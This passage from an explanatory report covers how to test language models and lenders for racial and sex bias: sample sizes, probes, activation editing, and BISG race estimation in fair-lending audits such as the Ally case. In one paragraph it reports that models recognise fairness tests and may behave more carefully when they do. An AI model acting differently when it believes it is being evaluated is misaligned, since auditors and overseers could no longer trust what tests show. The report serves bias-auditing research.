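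The test cases must also leave room for more than one reasonable answer. Most of the models Chen and Xiao tested shortlisted every candidate, so their decisions couldn't reveal a preference. Young and Matthews removed the patient's own pain rating from their main experiment because two of the four models in a pilot had repeated that number every time.

A test should mainly measure the model's decision, because the model's explanation may not describe what caused it. In the mortgage experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave inadequate collateral as a reason for 39.7% of denials in Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York State, but for 25.4% when the same applications had a mostly White neighbourhood. The ratio of the loan to the property's value, the only direct measure of collateral in the application, was the same in both versions. If applicants will receive the explanations, the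 test should count those separately.

### How many answers a five-point gap takes

Suppose a model sends 70% of patients from one set of districts to the emergency room and 75% of patients from a matched set. If a tester asks once about each patient in a pair, the model will send only the patient from the second set in 22.5% of pairs (0.75 × 0.30) and only the patient from the first set in 17.5% (0.70 × 0.25). The tester has to detect the five-point difference between those two figures.

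Young and Matthews give a standard formula for the smallest gap that a paired test can reliably detect:

> smallest detectable gap = 2.80 × s ÷ √n

The number of pairs needed to detect a real gap of 0.05 is (2.80 × s ÷ 0.05)², where s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. The factor 2.80 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% threshold. If each pair counts as +1, 0 or −1, then s is the square root of 0.225 + 0.175 − 0.05², or about 0.63. The test therefore needs about 1,250 pairs, or 2,500 answers. A gap half as large would take about four times as many.

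A test needs fewer pairs when the model's answers are less random. If only 7.5% of pairs differed in one direction and 2.5% in the other, the gap would still be five points, but about 300 pairs would be enough. Setting a model to always choose its most likely answer can help, although Bellibatlu and colleagues found that one model hosted on a provider's servers still gave contradictory answers with this setting.

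The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. A tester who asked 1,250 times about the same two postcodes would measure the gap between them accurately but learn little about other postcodes. Beyond a certain point, adding districts therefore helps more than repeating questions. Suppose the true gap averages five points but varies between pairs of districts, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Even with unlimited repetition, the tester would need about 32 pairs of districts to detect the average gap. With 40 answers for each district, the tester would need 63 pairs, or 5,040 answers in total.

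### What a null result rules out

A test that finds no gap can rule out gaps above a certain size, so that size should appear next to the result. Vohra and Ravikiran added more hiring comparisons until they could exclude a ranking penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 places on a list of four. The largest penalty Lukk reported, for Asian applicants, was 0.067 places. Vohra and Ravikiran's lending and triage tests could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.132 and 0.232 places, respectively, so they could have missed a penalty as large as the one Lukk found.

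The same study can give strong evidence against a large effect on one question and only weak evidence on another. In Young and Matthews's study, every difference in pain ratings between patients was reliably smaller than one point out of ten. But their first experiment, with only six medical cases, couldn't exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended strong opioids.

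Testers can plant a gap of known size in the data to find out what a test would miss. Vohra and Ravikiran planted a gap of 0.50 in their triage rankings and measured 0.48. When they planted 0.10, they measured 0.08, but the margin of error included zero, so the test could have missed a real gap that small.

Models may also recognise when they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to say in their own words what a request had been for, they described 89% of the rankings with identical applications as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of those with applications of varying quality. When the models instead chose from a list of answers that included "a test of fairness", the 2% rose to 70%. The figure was 74% for placebo rankings that compared no demographic groups, so the list itself evidently suggested the answer. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test,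 a finding of no bias in an obvious test may not hold in ordinary use. Gaps can also return when a prompt includes realistic context that a bare test leaves out.

A null result applies to the model version and settings that the researchers tested. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), switching a model to a more compact number format, which providers use to save computing power, changed 464 of its decisions on diabetes records, even though the model flagged the same number of records overall. Young and Matthews found that the share of identical White male patients who received the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models and settings. The share varied far less between patients of different races.

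The choice of cue also limits what a null result can show. Vohra and Ravikiran signalled race only through names, and they didn't check how often their models recognised the intended race. Their results are good evidence that large name-based gaps were absent from the tasks they tested, but little evidence of how the same models would treat an unnamed applicant who mentioned living in Brownsville.

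## Measurements inside the model

A model may have connected a cue with a group even if a changed-cue test finds no effect. Researchers with a copy of the model can look for the connection in the numbers it computes while processing the text. The companies that sell the leading models don't give outsiders access to those numbers, so most of this research uses smaller models that anyone can download.

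### Activations, probes and directions

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. GPT-OSS 20B, a downloadable model from OpenAI, uses 2,880 numbers per token. The model's layers update each list in turn, using the surrounding text. By the later layers, the numbers for the last token of "I work as a nurse" can reflect much of what the model associates with nurses.

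A single activation rarely means much, but a weighted sum of activations can. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a trait from such a sum. To train a probe for sex, researchers give the model many messages from users whose sex they know and record the activations. They then look for weights that make the sum high for women and low for men. Suppose a model had only two activations per token and the weights were 0.6 and 0.8. Activations of 5 and 5 would then give a sum of 7, while activations of 2 and 1 would give a sum of 2.

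The weights also define a direction in a space where each list of activations is a point, with one axis for each number. The score rises fastest along that direction. A quicker way to find a direction is to average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. Researchers can then push the activations along the direction while the model is running to see whether its answer changes, which is called steering.

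### Reading sex and class from a job

In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained probes on invented messages in which users stated their sex, their race (Black or White) and whether they were rich or poor. Each message also mentioned someone with different traits, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so the probes had to learn to tell the user from other people. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored above 0.98 for the three larger models, Magistral, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, and above 0.92 for the small OLMo 2.

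The researchers then applied the same probes to messages that mentioned only a job. They wrote 25 messages for each of 50 occupations and compared the probes' readings with figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The readings for sex closely followed the share of women in each occupation. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, was 0.866 for Qwen3, 0.823 for GPT-OSS and 0.785 for Magistral. The readings for class followed hourly wages less closely, with correlations of 0.701 for GPT-OSS, 0.430 for Magistral and 0.396 for Qwen3.

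A job therefore shifts a model's activations in much the same way as a statement of the user's sex. But rank correlation measures only order, so the result doesn't show that the models' base rates are accurate. The activations could rank nurses above plumbers without containing an accurate percentage for either job.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the models with workforce statistics for sex and class, but for race they had only a survey in which Americans rated how strongly they associated each job on a short list with Black or White people. GPT-OSS put 80.6% of the job pairs in the same order as the survey, OLMo 71.0%, and Magistral and Qwen3 58.1% each. A random order would match half. The survey ratings measure stereotypes, so the study doesn't show whether a model's activations follow the actual share of Black workers in a job.

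#### From training text to activations

OLMo's training text is public, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could search it for the source of these associations. They drew about a thousand passages for each occupation from a sample of 10 billion tokens and had GPT-5 label the sex of the person doing the job. The share of women in the passages correlated with the sex reading inside OLMo at 0.795. For sports, the correlation was 0.776.

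These are correlations, and the researchers don't claim to have shown cause. The share of women in the passages probably also resembles the share in the workforce, which OLMo could have learned from other kinds of text, such as articles about employment statistics. Researchers could test for cause by training two models on texts that differ only in how often nurses are women, then comparing the readings.

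### What a place name activates

Activations can contain more information about a place than a model gives in its answers. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and compared its written answers with estimates that a linear formula made from its activations. The written answers were as good or better for familiar figures such as population. For rarer figures, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the formula's estimates were much better, and the written answers clustered on a few values.

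The researchers gave the formula one advantage by fitting it to true figures for other counties. But they tested it on counties in states they had left out of the fitting, so its information about each of those counties had to come from the activations. All the figures were economic. If the same is true of ethnicity, a model's activations may contain a fairly good estimate of a district's racial make-up even when the model can't state it correctly.

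In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) found a direct link between places and race. They studied neurons, small units within a layer that each add a fixed pattern to the activations when active. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they trained probes to recognise which ethnic group a statement was about, then searched the last four layers for neurons whose patterns pointed in the same direction as the probes. For each neuron, they listed the 20 words it makes most likely to appear next. The list for one Black identity neuron in Llama-3.1-8B included "Mississippi", "Louisiana", "Harlem" and "Memphis", along with "Jamaica", "Nigeria" and "Jazz".

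The researchers kept only neurons whose words clearly matched a group, so the result shows that such neurons exist but not how typical they are. The list also contains words that the neuron promotes in the model's output. The restaurant example depends on the opposite step, in which reading "Harlem" activates something associated with Black identity, and the word list makes that step plausible but doesn't test it.

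#### A map of New York, or just spelling

A probe can also get a high score by using information that is obvious from the text. An earlier study reported that probes could predict the coordinates of named places from Llama 2's activations. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested how well a classifier could predict locations from short sequences of letters in the places' names. For places in New York City, spelling alone explained 33% of the variation in location. The published probes explained 22% for the smaller Llama 2 and 36% for the largest, which is no better than spelling after accounting for the margin of error.

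The names often contain a borough or a number, so a probe can locate them roughly even if the model has no map of the city. The probes did clearly better on places across the world and the United States, recovering 63% to 77% of what spelling left unexplained. Models of that generation may have had a good map of the world but a poor one of New York, and inferring a district from a restaurant would require a detailed map of the city.

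### How much a probe score proves

Garg found the same problem in an earlier study of user traits. In that study, probes predicted users' age, gender, education and social class from Llama 2's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier given only the text of the conversations reached 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal the traits, so the probes' high accuracy doesn't show whether the model represented those traits.

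This objection also applies to the near-perfect scores that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report for stated traits, but it is much harder to explain their results for jobs this way. A classifier that had learned only to detect phrases like "I'm a woman" would not be expected to rate nurses as more likely than plumbers to be women, so the association must come from the model itself.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, question whether probes trained on stated traits work in ordinary conversations. They trained such probes for 13 user attributes in three models. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on new messages with stated traits but only 0.39 to 0.43 on real conversations. Probes trained on real conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on such conversations. The team scored the probes against the model's own answers when asked about the user,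 because the aim was to read the model's guess, whether or not it was true.

A probe trained on stated traits may therefore miss much of what a model infers from a real chat. However, some of the 13 attributes, such as how much the user trusts AI, are unlike sex or class, and a one-sentence message about a job is simpler than a real conversation. So the findings for jobs can still be right for the messages Bouchaud and Ramaciotti wrote, but the same readings could be much less reliable for a user who mentions nursing halfway through a long chat about something else.

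### Why a readable trait may go unused

A model's activations contain much information that has no effect on a particular answer. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) demonstrates this with opinion polls. The study measured how much demographic groups, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats under 30, differed in their answers to Pew Research Center surveys. It then measured how far apart the same groups were in the activations of Mistral-7B. In one small component of the model, groups with similar opinions tended to be close together. The match was weakest for groups defined by race and religion.

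Mistral made little use of this information when it predicted how a group would answer. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed its predictions by less than 2% of their average error. Robbani also copied activations from one group's prompt into another's to see where identity affected the answers. The clearest effect was for groups defined by race and political ideology, which the model represented relatively poorly. For the groups it represented best, no effect remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The copying experiments covered only Mistral, and each changed a single layer, so they could have missed information that several layers share.

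#### Changing the activations

Researchers can show that a representation affects a model's answers by changing the activations while keeping the text the same. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked models to guess whether a user's parents came from France or Nigeria. As they pushed the activations further along the race direction, the answers moved steadily from one country to the other. Pushing along the class direction changed guesses about whether the user lived in the South Bronx or Manhattan, so the user's apparent class affected the inferred place, the reverse of the usual inference.

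Such experiments show that a model can use a direction, but not that it does so when giving ordinary advice, because the questions were close to direct requests for the trait and the push may have been stronger than the effect of any real cue. A push can also affect more than its target. Holmov and colleagues developed a method that changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer about a chosen trait in 78% of attempts, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a push in a random direction. But the same edits also changed its answers about the other traits 37% of the time on average.

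Hu and colleagues gave models sentences from hospital notes that mentioned only a patient's language or country and asked for the patient's race. Llama-3.1-8B classed 395 of 537 White patients as Asian, which may be partly because many White patients in these records spoke Russian. Reversing the effect of neurons associated with explicit racial terms corrected about 80% of these errors. Doing the same with neurons associated with countries and languages worked less well.

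Hu and colleagues suggest that many parts of a model process indirect cues, so other parts compensate when a few neurons change. But the neurons were in the last layers, where the model chooses its next word, so a simpler explanation is possible. Suppressing neurons that promote the word "Asian" would stop the model from giving that answer, whatever it had inferred.

#### Removing the effect of a natural cue

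In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the user mentioned things associated with a group, such as celebrating Kwanzaa. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. For each of five models, they measured how much these cues changed the model's activations and its recommendations.

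The two were often closely correlated, at 0.87 for Llama 3's responses to cues associated with Asian people. Cues associated with Black people shifted the recommendations in all five models, while cues associated with White people shifted them in none. In three of the models, the researchers also removed the direction that a type of cue shared across conversations. This often reduced the cue's influence more than an instruction to ignore demographics, which sometimes strengthened it.

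Removing the direction for one trait sometimes also affected films associated with another. In one test on Mistral-7B, removing the gender direction reduced the share of films associated with the user's gender by 16.9 percentage points and hardly affected the share associated with race. But in Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction also reduced the share of films associated with the user's age group.

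Yan and colleagues don't claim that the models inferred anyone's identity. A model might recommend films about Black families to a user who mentions Kwanzaa because the topics are related, and removing the activations that Kwanzaa produces would suppress that link too. A place name would raise the same difficulty, because part of what "Harlem" adds to a model's activations is the location, which the model needs when a user wants a restaurant nearby.

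### The college experiment

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) avoided part of this problem by finding the race direction in one set of texts and removing it in another. They tested hiring decisions by giving models real résumés from people in information technology, changing the candidate's apparent race or sex, and asking whether the candidate should get an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal.

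With a bare prompt, the instructions seemed to work, and the gap between Black and White candidates was close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With text from Meta's page, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. The gaps for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 6 to 9 points in the same direction. The models also favoured women over men, generally by less.

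The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity on Meta's page that could have encouraged the models to favour minority candidates. Text from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to write a brief justification before deciding, but returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

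#### Reasons that leave out race

Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the justifications, either by keyword search or by having GPT-4o review them. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning for 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and again found no mention of either. In one example, the model accepted Tamika Williams as "interview-worthy despite some format issues" but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly for its "outdated resume format". Gemini's explanations in Wong's triage test also did not mention ZIP codes.

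These résumés signalled race and sex through names and pronouns. For the college experiment, the researchers instead added one line to anonymous résumés, "Active Member, [College Name] Alumni Tech Network". The college was Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. Four downloadable models screened the résumés, using prompts that included Meta's company text and an instruction not to discriminate. The models still favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, so deleting names from résumés would not have prevented this preference.

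#### Editing the activations, step by step

To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks used affine concept editing, a method that moves every activation to a neutral point along the race direction. The central formula is:

> v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

Here v is the list of activations before the edit, v′ is the list after it, u is the direction, and b is the neutral score. v·u means multiplying each activation by the matching number in u and adding the results, as a probe does.

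A model with two activations per token is enough to show the calculation:

1. Average the activations for each group. Suppose the averages are (5, 5) for texts about Black people and (2, 1) for texts about White people.
2. Subtract one average from the other, which gives (3, 4). Divide each number by the standard deviation of that activation, so that highly variable activations don't dominate. If both standard deviations are 1, nothing changes. Then scale the result to a length of 1, which gives u = (0.6, 0.8).
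3. Find the neutral score. The two averages score 7 and 2 along u, so the midpoint is b = 4.5.
4. Move each new activation to the midpoint. Suppose the résumé that names Howard produces (3.5, 5.5), which scores 6.5. That is 2 too high, so the edit subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (2.3, 3.9). If the Georgetown version produces (2.5, 2.5), it scores 3.5, which is 1 too low, and the edit moves it to (3.1, 3.3).

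Both versions now score 4.5, so a probe that used this direction could not tell them apart. The model can still use other differences between them. The real edit makes the same change for race and gender together, at every token and in every layer.

A simpler method sets the score to zero instead of the midpoint. In the example, it would move the Howard résumé's score by 6.5 instead of 2. In early trials, this larger change damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

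#### Results and costs

Before the edit, gaps reached 7.6 points across the college experiment and a second test with names and very selective hiring. After it, the gap was below 2.5 points in every setting that Karvonen and Marks tested, and usually below 1. In an earlier study that they cite, a similar approach only halved the bias in two smaller models and worked poorly when the prompt's wording changed.

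The table shows the side effects of the edit. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that covers many school and professional subjects. The interview rate is the share of all candidates the model accepted in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
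| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Three of the models lost about one point or less on the exam, while Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. Karvonen and Marks say that the changes in interview rates mainly reflect the correction of bias, but this can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. The race gaps in these models were at most 11 points and the gender gaps were generally smaller, so raising every group to the level of the most favoured one should add no more than about 11 points to the average. The edit apparently also made Gemma-3 12B more lenient towards candidates in general, which an employer would notice even if the groups were treated equally.

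#### Was it race?

A college may suggest prestige, a region or a field of study as well as race, and any of these could have affected the decisions. Karvonen and Marks tried to limit this problem by pairing colleges of broadly similar standing in the same city: Howard with Georgetown in Washington, and Morehouse with Emory in Atlanta. They acknowledge that this can't isolate race.

Their main reply is that removing the race direction greatly reduced the gap. They had found that direction using invented scenarios that stated race outright or signalled it through names, and colleges played no part in defining it. If the models had favoured Howard for its computer science department, removing the direction should have made little difference. The preference therefore probably depended on something that a Howard affiliation and a typically Black name have in common.

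This is stronger evidence than a changed-cue test alone can provide, but the common factor may not be only race. Names are also associated with social class, so a direction based on names may include some of those associations. The edit also removed the gender direction, and Morehouse is a men's college, so gender may explain part of the effect. Researchers could check by applying the same edit to résumés that name two mostly White colleges of different prestige. If the edit also removed the gap between those résumés, the direction would contain more than race.

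Howard and Morehouse are also unusually strong cues, since people commonly describe them as "historically Black". A home address in Central Harlem or a past job as a nursing assistant would be a much weaker cue to a candidate's race. The experiment doesn't show whether either would activate the race direction strongly enough to change a hiring decision.

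## Audits of real decisions when race was not recorded

Karvonen and Marks could compare Black and White candidates because they had assigned the candidates' race themselves. Auditors of real lenders rely on applicants' records. Outside mortgages, American records usually omit race because the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally bar lenders from asking about it.

To check whether a car lender or a credit card company discriminates, an auditor has to estimate each customer's race, usually by applying BISG to surnames and addresses. This may be the same inference the auditor suspects the lender of making. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) points out that regulators are allowed to use imputed race to look for disparities, but nobody is allowed to use it to make lending decisions.

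Wrong guesses about individuals' race can make a disparity look much smaller or much larger than it is, even though an auditor needs only the average outcome for each group.

### The Ally case

The best-known audit of this kind led to what the US government called its largest settlement over discrimination in car loans. In December 2013, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, and the Department of Justice ordered Ally, a large car lender, to pay $80 million in damages and an $18 million penalty.

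Ally bought loans from more than 12,000 car dealers. It set a minimum interest rate for each borrower according to risk, and the dealer could add a markup of up to 2.5 percentage points, or 2 points on longer loans and for borrowers with the lowest credit scores. Ally shared the extra revenue with dealers, which gave them a reason to add a markup.

The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2013) describes an analysis of more than 800,000 loans that Ally bought in one year. The contracts did not record race, so the two agencies calculated BISG probabilities for the borrowers and used them directly in a statistical model of the markups. They concluded that Black borrowers had paid 0.29 percentage points more in markup than similar White borrowers, Hispanic borrowers 0.20 points more, and Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers 0.22 points more. For the average Black borrower, the difference came to more than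 $300 over the life of the loan.

In the settlement, Ally neither admitted nor denied these findings. In a separate statement, which American Banker reported, it denied the allegations.

#### Finding the people to pay

The CFPB announced that Ally's pricing had harmed more than 235,000 minority borrowers. BISG could estimate their number, but the CFPB did not know who they were.

*Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy, Part II* (2016), a partisan report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, is hostile to the agency but includes internal documents that show how the agency's staff approached the problem. One option was to pay people in proportion to their probability of belonging to a minority, so a borrower with a 40% probability who had paid $200 too much would receive $80. The other was to pay the full amount to everyone above a certain probability. The agency's staff calculated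 that this cut-off would have to be as low as 30% to 40% for the number of people paid to match the estimated number of victims.

Either way, some of the money would go to White borrowers. The staff first recommended contacting people with a probability above 80% and paying them unless they opted out. People between 40% and 80% would have to confirm that they qualified. The CFPB later announced the payments in *Harmed Ally borrowers have been sent $80 million in damages*.

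### What the critics got right

The CFPB published its method in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014). Its researchers tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications, for which lenders do record race. BISG's probabilities added up to 11,516 Hispanic applicants, 4% more than the 11,073 who had reported being Hispanic.

That total was close because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Among applicants with a probability of being Hispanic below 10%, BISG predicted 1,129 Hispanic people and there were 1,677. Among those above 90%, it predicted 6,312 and there were 5,883. Labels did much worse than probabilities. Counting only applicants with a probability of at least 80% would have given a total of 8,314, a quarter too low. That group would have included 1,084 people who were not Hispanic and missed more than a third of those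 who were.

In *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy* (2015), Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee attacked BISG, citing a lender that had tried it on its own mortgage applicants. The method identified only 18.9% of the Black applicants, and only 54% of the people it identified as Black were Black. These are error rates for labels, but the agencies in the Ally case had used probabilities. The figures are a good reason not to label individuals, but they don't show that the estimated gap in markups was wrong.

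Another criticism, which applies to the probabilities too, is that BISG relies on rates for the whole population rather than for borrowers. In the CFPB's own test, BISG estimated that 7.5% of mortgage applicants were Black, when the actual share was 6.2%. The agency replied that car buyers might resemble the population more closely. But an industry-funded study cited in the staff report found that 19.0% of Black households had no car, compared with 6.8% of White households, so the same problem probably affected car loans.

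#### Which differences to adjust for

The most serious dispute was about what counts as a similar borrower. In a 2014 memo on three other car lenders, CFPB staff reported that adjusting for credit tier, loan length and whether the car was new cut the gaps for Black and Hispanic borrowers by about half. The settlements with those lenders were based on figures without these adjustments. The agency had an argument for leaving out credit tier, at least, because the lender's minimum rate already reflected the borrower's risk and the markup was added to that rate.

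The staff report also gives an invented example of two dealers that each sell 100 identical cars. The first has 80 Hispanic and 20 White customers, sells its cars cheaply and marks up every loan by 2.5 points. The second has 20 Hispanic and 80 White customers, charges more for its cars and does not mark up its loans. Each dealer treats all its customers alike, and everyone pays the same in total. Yet across both dealers, Hispanic borrowers pay an average markup of 2 points and White borrowers 0.5.

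The gap in this example would be the same even with perfect records of race, so better guesses could not settle the dispute. The dispute is about whether a lender should be held responsible for differences between dealers as well as differences within each dealer.

#### Two methods, two opposite errors

Guessing race can itself distort the measured disparities, according to a 2013 memo quoted in the same report. CFPB staff concluded that their method might overestimate disparities by attributing to race some differences that came from geography. An expert for one lender had proposed using the BISG probabilities differently, in a method the lender called proportional weighting, but staff concluded that it would almost certainly underestimate disparities. They found both methods reasonable and kept their own.

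### Two ways to measure a gap

Earlier studies had found that BISG tended to exaggerate disparities, but nobody had explained why. In 2019, Chen and colleagues investigated by analysing two estimators, or rules for calculating a disparity when only probabilities of race are available.

The threshold estimator assigns a person to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a cut-off, such as 50%, and leaves out everyone else. It then compares the groups' average outcomes.

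The weighting estimator splits each person between groups, like the fractional count of Central Harlem's residents, and splits the outcomes in the same way. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the approval rate for a group A is:

> sum of (probability of A × outcome) ÷ sum of (probability of A)

#### The same labels, two different errors

Suppose a lender has 4,000 applicants from two groups, A and B. An auditor labels 1,000 of them A, of whom 700 really belong to A, and 3,000 of them B, of whom 2,700 belong to B. The label totals match the true group sizes of 1,000 and 3,000, and 85% of the labels are correct.

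Suppose first that approval depends only on a person's true group, at 60% for A and 80% for B. If 70% of the people labelled A are truly A and the rest are B, their approval rate is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 80%, or 66%. If 90% of the people labelled B are truly B and the rest are A, their rate is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60%, or 78%. The auditor measures a gap of 12 points instead of the true 20 because each labelled group includes people from the other, which brings the averages closer together.

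Now suppose that the labels come from addresses and that approval depends mostly on location. In one district, everyone is labelled A, and the lender approves 50% of applicants from both groups. Elsewhere, everyone is labelled B, and it approves 75% of the members of A and 83.3% of the members of B. The labelled groups therefore have approval rates of 50% and 82.5%, a gap of 32.5 points. But the 300 members of A who live elsewhere raise their group's true rate to 57.5%, and the 300 members of B in the first district lower theirs to 80%, so the true gap is 22.5 points.

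In the second situation, the labels group people by the same factor that determines their chances. The auditor has as many wrong labels as before, but the measured gap is now 10 points too large instead of 8 points too small. An auditor who knows only how accurate the labels are therefore can't tell whether the measured gap is too large or too small.

Weighting gives different answers. Suppose everyone labelled A has a 70% probability of belonging to A, everyone labelled B has a 10% probability, and both probabilities are perfectly calibrated. The table also includes a third method, a regression that estimates the two approval rates that best fit the outcomes, given each person's probabilities. In this example, the regression divides the gap between the labelled groups by 0.6, the difference between 70% and 10%.

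| Method | Approval depends on true group | Approval mostly follows location |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 20 points | 22.5 points |
| Threshold (labels) | 12 points | 32.5 points |
| Weighting | 7.2 points | 19.5 points |
| Regression on probabilities | 20 points | 54.2 points |

The regression is exactly right when approval depends only on race, but it is the least accurate method when approval depends on location. It attributes the whole difference between districts to race, then scales that difference up because the guesses about race are uncertain. The CFPB didn't publish its full procedure, but the Ally order describes putting BISG probabilities directly into a model, which is this kind of method. The figures in the table match the concern in the agency staff's memo that their own method could overestimate disparities and weighting could underestimate them.

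#### When weighting works

Chen and colleagues proved that the weighting estimator's error comes only from differences in outcomes between groups among people with the same surname and address, or whatever other information the auditor used. In one of their examples, a lender approves everyone in a rich district, where 70% of people belong to the advantaged group, and refuses everyone in a poor district, where 30% do. Weighting gives the true gap of 40 points, while labelling each person with their most likely group gives a gap of 100.

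Weighting underestimates the gap if the disadvantaged group does worse than its neighbours, and overestimates it if the group does better. Chen and colleagues illustrate overestimation with a lender that favours disadvantaged applicants at each income level but still approves far more people in the rich district. The true gap is 10 points, but using labels gives an estimate of 46. Applying the weighting formula to the same figures gives 18.4.

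Weighting is thus least reliable for finding a lender that treats neighbours differently because of their race, which is the plainest form of discrimination.

### Evidence from real records

Chen and colleagues used real mortgage data, with location as the only clue to race, and found that labels generally exaggerated the gap, by an amount that depended strongly on the cut-off. In the example above, raising the cut-off from 50% to 75% would leave nobody labelled A, which suggests why it matters so much. Weighting tended to underestimate the gap.

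Other studies agree only in part. Zhang (2018), in *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*, compared several ways of guessing race from mortgage records and found that BISG was the most accurate. But regressions that used its guesses tended to overestimate disparities, as Xin and colleagues note. Weighting seems to have underestimated the disparity in applications for small business loans from 2017 to 2019. Weighting with BISG gave a racial gap in approvals of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 when researchers estimated race from photographs. The photographs were also only a proxy, so the true gap is unknown.

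#### Insurance prices in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues separated the two kinds of error that the worked example illustrates. They took 1.85 million North Carolina voters, whose race is on record, and assigned each one the average car insurance premium for a person of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. The premiums were for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. They then labelled each voter with the most likely race, using the version of BISG that includes first names.

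Based on self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. To isolate the effect of mixing, the researchers replaced each premium with the average for the voter's true racial group and compared the labelled groups. The gap shrank to $1.71. With the actual premiums, the gap between the labelled groups was $3.42, 29% more than the true figure. Mixing reduced the gap, but the link between location, price and labelling errors more than offset that reduction.

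| Monthly premium compared with White voters | Self-reported race | Labels, mixing only | Labels, actual premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

For Hispanic and Asian voters, the labels underestimated the gap, so the direction of the error differed by group. Adjusting for age, sex and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment reduced the Black–White gap to $1.74 with self-reported race and $2.27 with labels, so the labels still exaggerated it.

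The voters did not pay these premiums. By design, neighbours of the same age and sex have the same premium whatever their race, so the data are an extreme case of prices that depend on location. Weighting should do fairly well here, but Xin and colleagues tested only labels. Their results show that labels can distort an audit in both directions, but not how large the distortion would be for an insurer's real customers.

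They also prove that labelling errors must shrink the measured differences between groups if equal numbers of people are mislabelled in each direction. They describe the errors in North Carolina as comparatively balanced, but the condition holds only loosely there, since the method labelled 140,072 Black voters White and 82,036 White voters Black.

### Remedies and their assumptions

An auditor cannot calculate the true gap between racial groups from probabilities of race alone. Each remedy adds an assumption or new information, and the auditor has to decide which assumption is most believable for the lender.

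#### Surname as an instrument

McCartan and colleagues use surname as a statistical instrument for race, meaning they treat it as a variable that affects the outcome only through race. They assume that surname has no connection with the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and match on other recorded characteristics. If so, any difference in approval between people with different surnames must come from race.

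Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) show in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* that the ordinary regression from the table above also gives the right answer under a similar assumption. The regression went wrong in the location example because addresses affected approval directly, so Fisher and colleagues suggest leaving addresses out and estimating race from surnames alone.

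Suppose the auditor divides the 4,000 applicants from the location example by surname instead, into 1,000 people with names that are 70% A and 3,000 with names that are 10% A. If surname doesn't affect approval within each racial group, the approval rates are 64.25% and 77.75%. The difference is 13.5 points. Dividing it by 0.6, the difference between 70% and 10%, gives the true gap of 22.5 points.

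Fisher and colleagues tested their method on partly simulated data from 2023 mortgage applications in Los Angeles. They measured the Black approval rate as a share of the White rate. The typical error in this ratio fell from 10.6 percentage points with weighting to 2.2 with their method. They also replaced the usual population rates with rates that accounted for income, so the improvement does not come only from the change of estimator.

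Leaving out addresses makes the estimate less precise, more so for some groups than others. In the CFPB's test, the correlation between estimated and reported race for Black applicants was 0.70 with BISG but 0.40 with surnames alone. For Hispanic applicants, it fell only from 0.81 to 0.78.

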